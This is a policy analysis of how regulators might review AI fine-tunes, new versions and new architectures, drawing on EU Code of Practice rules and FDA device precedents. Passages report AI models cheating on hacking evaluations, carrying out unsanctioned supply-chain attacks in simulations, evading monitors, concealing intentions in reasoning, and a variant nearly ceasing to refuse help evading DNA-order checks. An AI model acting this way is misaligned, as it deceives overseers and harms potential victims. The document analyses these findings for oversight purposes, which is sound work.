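| Earlier model | Later model | Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, later copy | 32-step attack on a company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

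OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and in that time the company's best result on Zero Energy went from complete failure to complete success. The larger step in version number coincided with the larger change on this test, which could be taken as support for using version numbers to judge how much a model has changed. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached the maximum score, so GPT-6.2 Astra could not show an improvement.

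The Mythos comparison casts more doubt on version numbers as a guide to risk, because both copies had the same name. The evidence is weak, since two equally capable copies would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. However, the later copy also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

#### Ability and behavior can move in different directions

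The models achieved the Zero Energy results under favorable conditions, so the results don't measure what an ordinary user could make them do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

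GPT-6 Astra's safeguards had improved along with its abilities. It declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures that SecurityWeek reports. But a better refusal rate may not offset a large increase in ability, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. This calculation is only illustrative, since real attempts are not independent and a company can suspend a suspicious account.

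Tests of GPT-6 Astra's behavior had mixed results. OpenAI said the model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. The AI Security Institute reported in September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks compromise software or services that the real target depends on. Both findings can be true because they concern different situations, but a regulator could not have summarized them by classifying the new model as safer or more dangerous than the old one.

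### Updates that change little

Many updates leave a model's behavior almost unchanged. The broadest evidence comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls' average change was close to zero.

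The researchers measured the change in each behavior as

(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave deceptive answers 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterward, its score would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

After fine-tuning on harmful data, the average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models changed least, and a model's size did not predict how much it changed. This suggests that some models may tolerate careless fine-tuning much better than others, although Qwen's result may have a technical explanation related to its architecture.

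An average score can hide a large change in one behavior. Gemma-4-31B had an average score of 0.079, but its score for deception was 0.425. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on Betley's original eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

The study has two other limitations that matter for lighter review. The researchers trained each combination of model and data only once, so they could not measure the variation between copies that Choi and colleagues found. They also excluded test prompts on the same subject as the training data. That made sense for measuring how far misalignment spreads, but Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment when prompts resembled the training data.

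Tests have also found many similarities between commercial updates and their predecessors. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was similar to its predecessor on most alignment tests, and that most prohibited behaviors it measured in GPT-5.6 remained rare. By May 2025, the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it described withdrawing only one in its account of the sycophancy problem.

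Similarity therefore helps predict what usually happens. If 95 of 100 small updates are harmless, a regulator that assumes each one is harmless will usually be right. But it cannot identify the other five from the architecture, the size of the training set or the version number. It needs at least some fresh tests of behavior, including tests suited to the new training data.

### Which tests carry over to novel architectures

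Reviewers have less experience to base predictions on when an architecture is novel. Some of their tests may also be unusable, or may run but give misleading results.

Latent-reasoning models and diffusion language models raise this problem most clearly. Many current models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A latent-reasoning model carries out some or all of these steps in its internal numbers. In Coconut, which Meta researchers described in 2024, the model feeds its latest internal state back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. A diffusion language model, such as DiffusionGemma, revises a whole block of text over several passes.

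| Evidence | What the method needs | Whether it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Results on practical tasks | A model that can follow a prompt and produce answers or commands | Yes, with some adjustment |
| Review of the model's reasoning | Readable text that reflects how the model reached its answer | Not for hidden reasoning; uncertain for diffusion |
| Probability the model gives to a fixed answer | A probability for each token, given those before it | Yes for state-space models; usually only an estimate for diffusion |
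| Trial fine-tuning | A training method that reaches the relevant parts of the model | Only if testers adapt the method |
| Interpretability tools | A way to decode the model's internal numbers | Developers usually have to rebuild the tools |
| Scaling forecasts | Results from several sizes of the same design | Not until the developer has those results |

#### Practical tasks

Task tests carry over best to new architectures because they measure what a model accomplishes. Zero Energy could test a Transformer, a state-space model or a diffusion model, as long as the model could send commands to a computer. Testers could also read the record of those commands whatever the architecture. They need that record as well as the score to detect cheating, which the institute reported in July that it had found in all of its hacking evaluations.

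The limits on a test may need to change for some designs. In an earlier comparison, the AI Security Institute gave models up to 100 million tokens for the 32-step network attack. A model that does much of its reasoning without producing tokens, or that revises the same token many times, could use far more computing power within the same limit. The institute has separately found that allowing more computing power changes the measured capability, so a limit on compute or cost would make the comparison fairer.

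Measuring the probability of a fixed answer depends more on architecture. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* used this method to test whether fine-tuning had made harmful answers more likely relative to good ones. A conventional model gives a probability for each successive token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. A diffusion model does not generate tokens in that order, so researchers generally have to estimate the answer's probability.

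#### A possible false reassurance

The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B shows how a test can run normally on a new architecture and still mislead. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which trains small additions to selected parts of a model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B is a hybrid in which 16 of the 64 layers use full attention and the other 48 use a state-space mechanism to pass information between tokens. LoRA changed other components in every layer, but it did not change the state-space mechanism.

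The researchers suggest this may be why the harmful data had so little effect. The model may be resistant, or their method may have had less influence on it than on conventional models. A reviewer who saw only the score of 0.001 could not tell which. Repeating the experiment with a method that also changes the state-space parts would help settle the question.

#### Readable reasoning

Chains of thought can reveal problems that a model's answers do not. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A developer monitoring that text would have had a clue to what the training had done, but a latent-reasoning model could change in the same way without leaving one.

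Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should protect a model's written reasoning as a source of evidence. They point out that a Transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it produces the next token, so on a sufficiently hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor that reads this text therefore has access to part of the computation. On easier problems, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it can leave out important steps.

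"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. More training that rewards only correct results could make the reasoning text harder to understand, and training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to conceal bad intentions. A model with a latent-reasoning architecture might not need to write out its reasoning at all. The paper recommends that developers measure how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when choosing an architecture or deciding whether to release a model.

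They do not propose banning latent reasoning. A design that uses it might be worth adopting if it is highly capable and can be monitored reliably in another way, but a small gain in capability might not justify losing readable text. The disagreement is about how reliable chains of thought are and how much a developer should give up to keep them. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, so readable text from a conventional model does not guarantee effective monitoring either.

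#### Interpretability and forecasts

Researchers use interpretability tools to infer what a model is doing from its internal numbers. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona with a tool trained on one layer of GPT-4o. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the tool showed that this pattern was already more active, while ordinary tests still measured zero misalignment.

Developers cannot apply the same tool unchanged to a different model, because the same internal number will not have the same meaning. Wang and colleagues caution that their tools worked partly because a brief fine-tune left most of the model's internal patterns similar, and that longer training might require other tools, even for a conventional model. Interpretability evidence may therefore fail to carry over between two versions with the same architecture. A novel architecture adds the harder problem of finding where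 the relevant information is. In a state-space model, for instance, some of it is in the state that the model carries from one token to the next.

Forecasts are also specific to a design. A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls as compute increases. A common form is

error = *a* × compute⁻ᵇ

where developers estimate *a* and *b* from smaller models. Suppose *b* is 0.05 for an existing design and 0.10 for a new one. (These values are invented.) A thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the first design's error by about 29% and the second's by about 50%. A developer that used the old value for the new design would badly underestimate its improvement.

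To help plan safeguards, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. If an estimate relies on the old design's scaling law, a model with a more efficient architecture could exceed that level much sooner than estimated.

### Measure 7.5 of the EU Code

The Code addresses some of these problems in Measure 7.5. In its report to the AI Office, a developer must explain whether its model materially changes the wider risk landscape in ways that affect how developers assess or reduce systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues give four examples of relevant information:

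- scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities
- the characteristics of a novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capability
- facts that affect how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read
- training techniques that make it materially easier or more efficient to train a model across separate sites

Under this measure, a developer that replaced its Transformer with a much more efficient latent-reasoning model would probably have to report both the efficiency gain and the loss of readable reasoning. If further training made a conventional model's reasoning materially harder to read, its developer would have to report that too. A novel architecture might not need a separate explanation if it was no more capable or efficient and didn't affect safeguards.

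Measure 7.5 requires developers to report information, but it does not require an extra test, delay a release or oblige them to keep a model's reasoning readable. Like California's transparency report, the explanation should take too little work to give developers much reason to prefer an update. It could still help officials notice that an old test or forecast no longer works. When the AI Office lets a developer submit its full report late, the interim report must include this information.

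The Code also requires developers to keep a detailed description of each model's architecture, which the AI Office can request. The description could help officials check a claim under Appendix 2 that two models are similar.

### Whether today's tests could block safer designs

Tests fitted to current models could lead reviewers to reject a better one. Suppose a new architecture reasons in a form that people cannot read, but its developer has built a decoder that catches 98% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. A conventional model's readable reasoning allows a monitor to catch 90%. A rule that demanded a readable chain of thought would favor the less closely monitored model. A rule that required developers to catch at least 90% of planted attempts would accept both. (The figures are invented.)

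The objection is therefore stronger against requirements that specify a method than against requirements to demonstrate a result, such as detecting sabotage or limiting help with cyberattacks. The Code's introductory principles allow for the second approach, since they favor recognizing alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

A requirement based on results does not remove all the extra work for the developer of a novel architecture, who still has to build a decoder and persuade reviewers that it works, while a conventional developer can use established monitors. This extra work resembles the delay that Stern found for the first device in a product category, and published guidance or shared testing tools could reduce it. The planted attempts may also be easier to detect than real ones.

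Sometimes neither the developer nor the reviewers will be able to monitor a latent-reasoning model as well as a conventional one. They will then know less about its risks, even if it is safer. Task tests may be enough for a model that only translates recipes, but the missing evidence would be a stronger reason to limit an agent's access or delay its release if it could break into company networks.

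## Which AI developers can use lighter review

A rule that favors small changes favors incumbents, the companies that already have reviewed or marketed products, mainly when developers may compare a new product only with their own earlier ones. A new company then has nothing to cite, however conventional its design. If developers may cite anyone's products, a new company can also get lighter review by making something similar to a competitor's. US device rules allow this, while the EU's Code of Practice mostly restricts companies to citing their own products.

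### Citing a competitor's device

Under 510(k), a maker can cite almost any legally marketed device that does not need premarket approval, no matter who made it. The FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* allows makers to cite devices that are no longer on sale and directs them to a public database searchable by product type or manufacturer. A start-up with its first X-ray triage program could look up the programs the agency has cleared and cite the most similar one without the competitor's permission.

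The FDA has long wanted newcomers to have this access. In its 1986 guidance, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the agency warned that if it judged equivalence too narrowly, new makers of older device types "would not have marketing equity." Congress had created 510(k) to prevent such unfairness.

Thousands of companies have used the 510(k) pathway. *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization* (Everhart, Foroughi and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,952 companies behind the 47,712 devices that the FDA authorized in eight medical specialties between 2005 and 2024, almost all through 510(k). New makers of devices with software kept entering the market, but only about 40% of the product types with software had more than one maker. Some markets may be too small for a second company, and in others the first company may hold patents.

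It is less clear how often makers of AI devices cite competitors' products. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 such devices from 2024, of which 159 went through 510(k). At least 20 probably cited the maker's own product, because they were Special 510(k)s for modified devices. For the rest, the study does not separate a maker's own predicates from its competitors'. A newcomer that can cite an existing device may also save time, since the median De Novo request took about seven months longer than the median 510(k).

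#### How a pioneer can slow its followers

The maker of a new drug gets a period of exclusive rights over its clinical data, but a company that creates a device category through De Novo does not, so competitors can cite its device in their own applications right away. However, Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024) point out in *Beyond the 510(k)* that the first company can argue for demanding tests in the new category's rules. Apple supported its ECG app, which checks for an irregular heart rhythm, with a study of 602 people, and the category's rules now require clinical testing from every follower. Of the five later clearances that relied on the app, three went to Apple itself and the others to Samsung and Fitbit, both established companies.

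Aboy and colleagues warn that a pioneer in AI devices with the largest dataset could set an accuracy standard that companies with less data can't meet. A later company may also be admitting patent infringement if it tells the FDA that its device works like the pioneer's, but if it stresses the differences, it may fail the equivalence test.

### Citing one's own model

Appendix 2 of the EU Code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models to cite them as safe reference models. Samwald and colleagues extend this presumption to another company's model only if the developer has all the information it needs for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. Few companies would give a competitor that much information about a model whose parameters they keep private. A developer could try to show in some other way that it knew enough, but it would need a wider safety margin.

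Safety is a good reason for this restriction. A device maker can buy a competitor's infusion pump and take it apart, but a customer of a closed AI model can only send it prompts, usually through filters, and does not know what was in the training data. A comparison based on public information would therefore often be unreliable.

Still, under the Code, an incumbent's novel architecture may qualify for lighter review when a start-up's ordinary Transformer does not. Suppose both models score 40 on every relevant benchmark for biological weapons, and the incumbent's fully assessed flagship scores 45. If the incumbent has no other reason to expect a materially higher risk, it can skip outside evaluation for that risk. The start-up has to look for outside evaluators and give them several weeks to test its model.

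One of the Code's exemptions does allow comparison with a competitor's model. A developer does not have to meet the Code's security requirements, which are meant to prevent model theft, if its model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, regardless of who made that model. A thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. A start-up can run both models to compare them.

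### An incumbent, a start-up and an adapter

The table applies Appendix 2 to companies that want to offer a model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The last column shows what each company could cite if the Code accepted competitors' products, as 510(k) does.

| Developer | Reference model under the Code | Likely review | Reference under a rule like 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent releasing a smaller model | Its own flagship | Lighter, if the model is similarly safe | Its own or a competitor's model |
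| Start-up training its first model from scratch | Usually none | Full | A competitor's model |
| Company adapting an open-weight model with up to a third of the original compute | None needed | No provider duties for the model | None needed |
| Company adapting an open-weight model with more than a third | The original, if it has enough information | Usually full | The original or another company's model |

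The start-up's disadvantage may last for only one model. Once the start-up has completed a full assessment and reported to the AI Office, it can cite its first model when it releases a second. But it has to complete the full assessment when it has no revenue from earlier models, and it could run out of money before it releases the second.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Most companies that adapt such models stay far below the one-third limit, so they don't need lighter review. A company that exceeds the limit may need more than the parameters, because a full assessment can also call for details of the training data and past test results, which the original developer may not have published. The original model must also qualify as a safe reference model, and an outside company may be unable to find out whether a recent model has had a full assessment.

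Even with all this information, the adapter's model would usually exceed the benchmark cap, since a company that spends so much on further training probably wants a more capable model. A model for a narrow purpose, such as translation, that gained no dangerous skills would be more likely to stay under the cap. China's lighter filing rule is easier for outsiders to use, because a company can register a service built directly on someone else's filed model.

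### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of testing is the same for a large developer as for a small one. If a full assessment cost $4 million (an invented figure), it would add 1% to the cost of a $400 million training program and 40% to the cost of a $10 million one.

Published estimates of compliance costs range from a fraction of a percent to 17%, largely because they cover different products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. Yew and colleagues use the same estimate, and both papers repeat a €400,000 figure, so they do not independently confirm each other. The figures might be useful to a company selling CV-sorting software, but they are of little use for estimating compliance costs for the largest general-purpose models.

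*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and used this result to argue for stricter rules. The estimate was based on a parliamentary proposal from before the Act was final, so it leaves out the current Code's requirements for outside evaluation and does not give the cost of a full assessment under that Code.

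Defenders of review can reasonably reply that testing costs little compared with frontier training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training program in 2026, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. These figures rest partly on a consultancy's analysis, but even if the true costs were half as high, a few million dollars of testing would not determine whether a leading developer built a model.

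The reply is weaker near the EU's threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) uses an estimate of about $100 million for training with 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same price per operation, training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million. A modification that used a third as much compute would cost about $3.3 million, so the modifier would pay more for the hypothetical $4 million assessment than for the training.

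Delay adds to the expense. A start-up that spends $50 million a year would spend almost $4 million during 20 business days of outside testing. It could avoid some of this cost by having outsiders test the model while its own staff finished their checks.

Stricter requirements for companies that adapt models could also drive some of them out of the market, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). If regulators required each of these companies to produce a safety case, a documented argument that its model is acceptably safe, there might be too few qualified experts to meet the demand. Large developers would probably outbid small ones for those experts.

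The Code lets small and mid-sized companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. They still have to do the testing, which is likely to be the larger expense.

### Experience with reviewers

A company that has been through review before knows what evidence officials expect and whom to ask. This may partly explain why financially constrained firms were somewhat rarer among Stern's pioneers than among the followers, although their lack of money could also explain it.

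The FDA decided Apple's De Novo requests for the ECG app and a related heart-rhythm feature in 28 and 33 days, while the average De Novo request took 338 days. Apple's resources and preparation may have helped, but Aboy and colleagues also suggest that review times vary with the workload of the FDA's specialist panels. Two requests from one company are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

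Under the EU Code, a start-up with few contacts could struggle to find outside evaluators. The Code lets a developer proceed without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

### Early access to the US framework

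Incumbents may also learn the rules before other developers. In August 2026, the White House showed its voluntary framework for testing advanced models to a "select group of tech companies" and generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

Twenty-eight organizations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that the secrecy puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. It warns that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could entrench their models and let those companies shape the regulation in their favor. The signatories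 accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security, but want it to disclose the standards, requirements and procedures. Democrats also pressed the White House about the framework in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

Early access would be most useful for planning. A company that knew whether each new version needed its own 30 days of government access could decide how many versions to release in a year, and would be less likely to schedule a launch and then have to postpone it. The letter gives no example of a developer that has lost money or customers this way, and a small company whose model falls below the order's hacking threshold would lose little. A start-up approaching the threshold for the first time is more likely to be harmed.

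### Exemptions for older products

The Code's exemption for older models mainly helps companies that were already selling models, while 510(k)'s exemption for older devices became available to every later device maker. Under 510(k), a company founded in 2026 may cite another company's device from before May 28, 1976, but it has no model of its own from before July 10, 2025 to cite under the Code. The main exception is that it can cite another developer's open-weight model from before that date if the developer also published enough about how the model was made.

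### Thresholds that spare small developers

Many small developers never face these disadvantages, because their models fall outside the rules. Interface, a European think tank, reports that the Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers at any time. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the EU's compute threshold. A start-up can sell a small model with a novel architecture in the EU without having to look for a safe reference model. The US order would not cover the model either, unless it was exceptionally good at hacking.

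Thresholds based on company size are harder to defend. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that they could miss important developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small organization with an influential model. It adds that even OpenAI and Anthropic might count as relatively small by headcount. A threshold based on what a model can do would spare most start-ups without exempting a dangerous model because its developer had few employees.

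But a capability threshold only delays the problem for a start-up that succeeds. When its model becomes good enough to compete with those of the leading developers, the start-up has to go through its first full review, while those developers can cite models they have already assessed.

### Novel architectures from incumbents

Review that favors incumbents would not necessarily reduce the number of new designs, because incumbents also develop them. Google developed DiffusionGemma, and Meta researchers developed Coconut. Large companies can afford experiments that fail, and under the Code they can compare a new architecture with their own assessed models.

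Incumbents may have less reason than start-ups to bring a new architecture to market. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces the monopolist's existing profits. Suppose an incumbent earns $80 million a year from its Transformer and could earn $100 million from a better architecture. Switching would gain it $20 million a year, whereas a start-up that took over the market with the same design would gain $100 million. Competition among the leading developers weakens this effect, since an incumbent that holds back a better design may lose customers to another. The effect is likely to matter most where review keeps out start-ups and the remaining incumbents sell similar models.

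## How to review fine-tunes, new versions and new architectures

The FDA knows what it is reviewing because a drug is a particular molecule. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists this among the conditions that make approval regulation workable. Drug regulators also know which firms are developing drugs, can see when those firms run trials, and have established ways to measure common harms such as liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell think advanced AI meets these conditions poorly.

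Review is difficult partly because the product is hard to define. One company can change a model's parameters, and another can connect the model to software that gives it new abilities. Either change may alter the risk, so the regulator must decide which changes create a new product. The definition also matters after release. Regulators can combine reports on thousands of patients with the same hip implant, but if an AI model causes harm, they must first work out which other models the finding applies to.

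There is also no full list of the harms to test for. The stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell expect a similar bias in red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined.

Enforcement is hard even in established fields. Drug makers promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell find no comparable oversight of advanced AI developers.

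Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Drug regulation took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the US government act against drugs already on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and makers did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962. AI regulators could similarly learn from registration and reporting rules how to define products and which tests are informative. Enforcement may be easier for the largest models, because the companies that supply computing power can see large training runs. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that under a gradual approach the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

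### Proposals for defining a change

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends an approval gate just before a general-purpose model becomes widely available. Regulators would begin with light approval requirements and extensive disclosure, then set firmer standards as they learned more. Developers would list the modifications they planned or could foresee, and a significant change could lead to an outside audit. The institute leaves regulators to define which changes are significant. A company that built a product on an approved model would need further approval only for high-risk or critical uses, such as running an energy system.

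*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register in which one entry can cover a whole family of models, much as the FDA lets a company register several strengths of a drug together. GPT-3 shows the need for such entries, since the family had eight models when OpenAI published it and at least fifty by 2024.

Each entry would describe the family's most capable member by size, training compute, amount of training data and specific dangerous abilities. A developer would file a complete new entry if a version exceeded that member by, for example, 20% on any of these measures. Otherwise, the developer would report only the new version's name. Developers would have a reason to put all their models in one family, so McKernon and colleagues would make the whole family meet any requirement that its strongest member triggered.

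A series of small updates could get around the 20% rule. Read literally, the proposal compares each version with the most capable one so far, so five successive increases of 19% would multiply a model's size by about 2.4 without requiring a complete new entry. Three of the four measures also describe what went into a model rather than what it does. McKernon and colleagues would prefer to rely on tests of ability, but said in 2024 that reliable tests did not yet exist.

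Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a test based mainly on effects. It concerns government agencies that use AI to make decisions, not products for sale. If an agency updates software that helps decide disability claims, the update may in effect change the rule that applicants have to satisfy. Caputo would treat a model change as material if it significantly affected outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. Signs of this would include:

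- a shift in the share of claims that the agency approves, beyond a limit set in advance
- a shift in the factors behind decisions, for example from work history to medical evidence
- worse results for a particular group, even if overall accuracy improves
- a new architecture

After a material change, the agency would have to update its records on the system, give public notice and explain the expected impact.

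Caputo suggests that moving to a new architecture might warrant more scrutiny than retraining an old one. In product review, this would favor incremental updates even when the retrained model and the new-architecture model behaved identically. The extra scrutiny is easier to justify when a new architecture makes an existing test unusable.

### Six design rules

#### Trigger review by measured change

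In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning reduced how often a model recommended urgent care for acute symptoms from 29.0% to 10.8%. The EU's definition of a substantial modification sets no numerical threshold, so lawyers would have to decide whether this drop required a new assessment. Under the first design rule, the regulator would set limits in advance and review any model that exceeded them.

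*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, provides a simple measure:

drift = requests with a different outcome / all requests tested

An outcome is the type of response, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each decline 100 of the same 1,000 requests, but the new version answers 20 that the old one declined and declines 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is still 10%, while drift is 4%. Reviewers can then read the 20 new answers to see whether any are dangerous. The measure does not detect a wrong answer that replaces a correct one, so *RADE* recommends checking correctness separately. It also recommends two sets of requests, one that stays the same across versions and one that is new.

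For changes in ability, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research center, suggest adding up the differences in a model's scores for several broad abilities:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + …

If one update raises the first ability by 0.5 and the next raises the second by 0.5, the final model is at a distance of 1 from the original. The distances between successive versions add up to the total distance as long as no ability rises in one update and falls in another. However, a loss of ability counts as much as a gain, so a safety regulator would do better to count only gains in dangerous abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues also measure only a model's abilities and leave its tendencies to future work. Their distance would not have revealed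 that an early variant of GPT-6.2 had almost stopped refusing to help users evade checks on DNA orders.

If 5,000 companies each fine-tuned one model a year and each model took two weeks of staff time to test, testing them all would occupy about 200 people full time. Most fine-tunes would therefore have to go through automated tests, with human testers concentrating on models with dangerous abilities.

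Developers can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a system, but claims about a model's output need new evidence after a material change (*When benchmark inferences do not compose*, 2026). Tests should cover the whole product, because stored memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behavior even when the parameters stay the same (*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, 2026).

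#### Compare with a fixed baseline

A regulator that compares each update only with the version before it can approve a series of updates that gradually make a product worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for a diagnostic program in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured the share of sick patients that the program detected and the share of healthy patients that it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

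In one simulation, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. At that rate, twenty updates would lower each by 12.5 points. When the approval policy compared each update only with the latest approved version, the program ended up significantly worse on both measures.

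Comparing every update with the first version would have stopped that decline, but it did worst in another simulation, where the proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Under this rule, a program that has risen from 80% to 90% accuracy can fall back to 81% and still beat the original, losing almost all its gains. Comparing each update with the latest version produced the best average performance in this simulation, although it had failed in the first.

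The policies that worked in both simulations required an update to be acceptable when compared with every previously approved version. The fixed baseline should therefore set a minimum that the regulator raises when a better version passes a full review.

Repeated testing also creates a statistical problem. If a maker submits 20 bad updates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Feng and colleagues controlled this risk with policies that set an allowance for mistakes. Each test used up part of the allowance, and updates needed stronger evidence to pass when little remained. The policies treated simple models and neural networks alike, because approval depended only on performance.

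A regulator that adopts this rule has to keep old versions working and run more comparisons. The strongest reason to doubt the results is that the simulated patients stayed much the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such methods control errors only under that condition. Real hospitals get new kinds of patients, and the networks that hackers attack also change. Reviewers can partly address this by running the old version on current cases instead of relying on its old scores.

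#### Let reference status expire or be withdrawn

Unlike 510(k), the third rule would let regulators withdraw a model's reference status if the model proved unsafe, and require them to check its descendants for the same flaw. If the flaw came from the training data, they would check models that shared the data or started from the faulty parameters. A model whose developer only cited the reference for comparison might not have the flaw, but it would need a new reference.

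A register of models makes this possible if it records which model each one came from. *Silent Updates* (2026), an audit of how developers disclose changes after release, examines, among other things, whether outsiders can match the model in use to a published safety evaluation. If they can't, a regulator may not know which products to check.

The rule would be expensive when a popular model lost its status, because companies that had built on it would face new tests through no fault of their own. A widely used open-weight model could have even more descendants than the early surgical meshes did. Regulators could start with the most dangerous uses and give the other companies time to comply, as the EU's Code of Practice does with its six-month period.

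Automatic expiry is harder to defend than withdrawal. McKernon and colleagues suggest time limits on register entries, two years in one passage and three in another, partly because developers learn to build more capable models with the same compute. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants generally preferred to update risk models when the evidence changed, not by the calendar alone. A fixed schedule can be too slow when the technology changes quickly and can waste effort when nothing important has changed. The same objection applies to reference models, so an expiry date should be a backup in case nobody notices that the evidence is out of date.

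#### Approve change plans in advance

A developer that expects to retrain a model every month should not need a full review each time. Change control plans already allow repeated updates to medical devices within agreed limits. But a useful plan requires the regulator and the developer to agree on tests before they know exactly what the updated model will be like. The developer also has a reason to list as many future changes as it can.

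Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behavior, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. This is a serious objection to permitting any fine-tune below a certain size, but a weaker one to permitting release only after the finished model passes specified tests.

The developer should not use those same tests to choose which model to release. Suppose it trains ten versions that each answer 94% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each on 200 questions. The best of the ten will typically score between 96% and 97% by luck, enough to pass a 95% requirement that none of them really meets. That version would usually score below 95% on a fresh set of questions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* says more generally that evaluation of a new version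 should be independent of the scores its developers used to select it.

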